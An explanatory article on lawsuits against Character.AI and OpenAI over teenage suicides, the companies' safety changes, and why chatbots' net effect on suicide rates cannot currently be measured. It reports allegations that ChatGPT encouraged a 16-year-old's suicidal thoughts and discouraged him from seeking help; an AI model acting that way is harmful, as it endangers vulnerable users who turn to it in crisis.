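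In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle that case and several others. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs object to the release decision as well as the model's answers, alleging that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to release GPT-4o before a competitor's product.

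The companies changed their products without withdrawing them. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and retrained its main model with advice from mental health clinicians. On a set of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91%. These conversations were deliberately difficult, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists further protections for teenagers in October 2026. Character.AI went further in November 2025 and barred people under 18 from open-ended chats. That protects teenagers the chatbots might harm, but also takes the service away from any it was helping.

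### What a net figure would need

To decide whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they cause, an analyst would have to know how many users would have died without them. That depends on what users would have done instead, such as calling a friend or a helpline, searching the web, or telling nobody. The answer probably differs between a lonely adult with no access to a therapist and a teenager whose parents are in the next room.

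Individual cases cannot show a chatbot's overall effect on suicides. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, roughly 70,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A 1% change in either direction would mean about 700 more or fewer deaths, which nobody could detect by counting lawsuits. The families of people who died can sue, but someone who decided to live after a conversation has no reason to appear in any record. With cars, a fall in crashes shows the lives saved, but nobody has shown whether chatbots have raised or lowered the total number of suicides.

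A randomised trial of whether chatbots reduce suicide would need about 17 million people in each of two groups for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in the suicide rate. Researchers would also have to find a way to keep one group away from chatbots. A company could more easily compare two versions of its safeguards by measuring how many users contact a helpline. That would help it choose the better version, but would not show whether either version saves lives compared with having no chatbot.

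Even a reliable figure for suicides would leave out the chatbot's other effects, such as improved homework or increased loneliness, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh those against a death. The existing data are also split between OpenAI, which has the conversations but usually doesn't learn whether a user has died, and health authorities, which record deaths without knowing what the person had asked a chatbot.
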